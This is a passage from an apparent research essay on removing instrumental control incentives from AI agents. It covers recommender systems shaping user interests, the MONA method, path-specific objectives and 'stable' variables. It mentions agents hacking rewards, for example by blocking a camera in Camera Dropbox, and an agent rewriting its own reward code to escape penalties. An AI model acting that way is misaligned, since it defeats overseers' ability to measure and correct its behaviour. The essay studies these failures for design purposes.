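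Another commenter describes a case in which the cut does work. A recommender suggests up to five posts, one at a time, and the user leaves at the first one they don't click on. The user clicks on cat posts half the time. They click on a first panda post only 40% of the time, but if they do, they click on every panda post after it. Five panda posts therefore get 0.4 × 5 = 2 clicks on average, and five cat posts get 0.97. If the recommender must calculate as though the user's interest in pandas never changes, its estimate for panda posts is only 0.66 clicks, so it shows cats. It no longer cultivates an interest in pandas to get clicks, but users who would have been glad to develop that interest miss out on it.

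Whether there is an ICI to remove can also depend on what the analyst counts as the agent. Carey gives the example of a simple reinforcement learner. If only the component that picks actions counts as the agent, its influence on the next state appears in the diagram as a side effect, but Carey warns that this influence may still be finely tuned to the objective. Methods exist for deciding which variables are really decisions, but Carey notes that they also depend on modelling choices.

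MONA has the same weakness. The paper proves that if the approval score equals the most reward any policy could earn from the next state onward, a MONA agent behaves as well as an ideal ordinary learner. It presents this as evidence that the method needn't limit an agent's abilities. But if the reward can be hacked, both agents will hack it. In Camera Dropbox, such a score would favour blocking the camera, because two boxes earn more than one. The diagram would still show no ICI on later states. The method's safety therefore depends on the overseer's approval reflecting what people want from the future, not just how much reward it contains.

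### When removal is the safer choice

Farquhar and colleagues would reply that nobody can state the right direction for a delicate variable. It may be unethical for a company to decide which political views its users should hold. It may be illegal to reward an agent for moving a market price in either direction. If the variable is the code that computes the agent's reward, the agent could rewrite the code and escape any penalty for doing so. In such cases, leaving the incentive in place means accepting whichever direction increases the agent's reward.

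This reply holds in the running model when the agent has no other reason to act. If *c* = 0, removing the incentive leaves *X* at its baseline, and the principal neither gains nor loses, whatever the sign of *e*. Suppose the designer thinks influence is equally likely to help by 1 or harm by 3. The principal then loses 1 on average if the incentive stays, so removing it is better. If influence is equally likely to help or harm by the same amount, removal makes no difference on average but eliminates the risk.

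If *c* isn't zero, the agent still moves *X* for other reasons, and removing the incentive may increase the movement. With advertisements that pay 3, satisfaction falls by 2 with the incentive and by 3 without it. In general, removing the incentive makes the change in *X* smaller only if *c* is smaller in size than *ab* + *c*. A designer who doesn't know whether subscribers like or dislike a change can't assume that removing the incentive will make the change smaller.

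Farquhar and colleagues address this by adding a condition that the delicate variable must be *stable*, meaning that side effects on it are unlikely to be bad. They compare such a variable to a puzzle box, which opens under the right pressure in the right places but survives being used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable because people already face influences from many directions, but that this could fail if the posts that most interest a user happen to be the ones that would radicalise that user. One bad example is enough to show that a variable is unstable, but how to prove stability remains an open problem.

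A designer with a good simulator can at least measure what removing the incentive would do. The designer runs the ordinary agent, the path-specific agent and the default policy, and records the average signed change in the variable under each. The difference between the ordinary agent and the path-specific agent is the effect of the incentive. The difference between the path-specific agent and the default policy is the side effect that would remain after removal. If users would welcome the effect of the incentive, the designer should keep the incentive.
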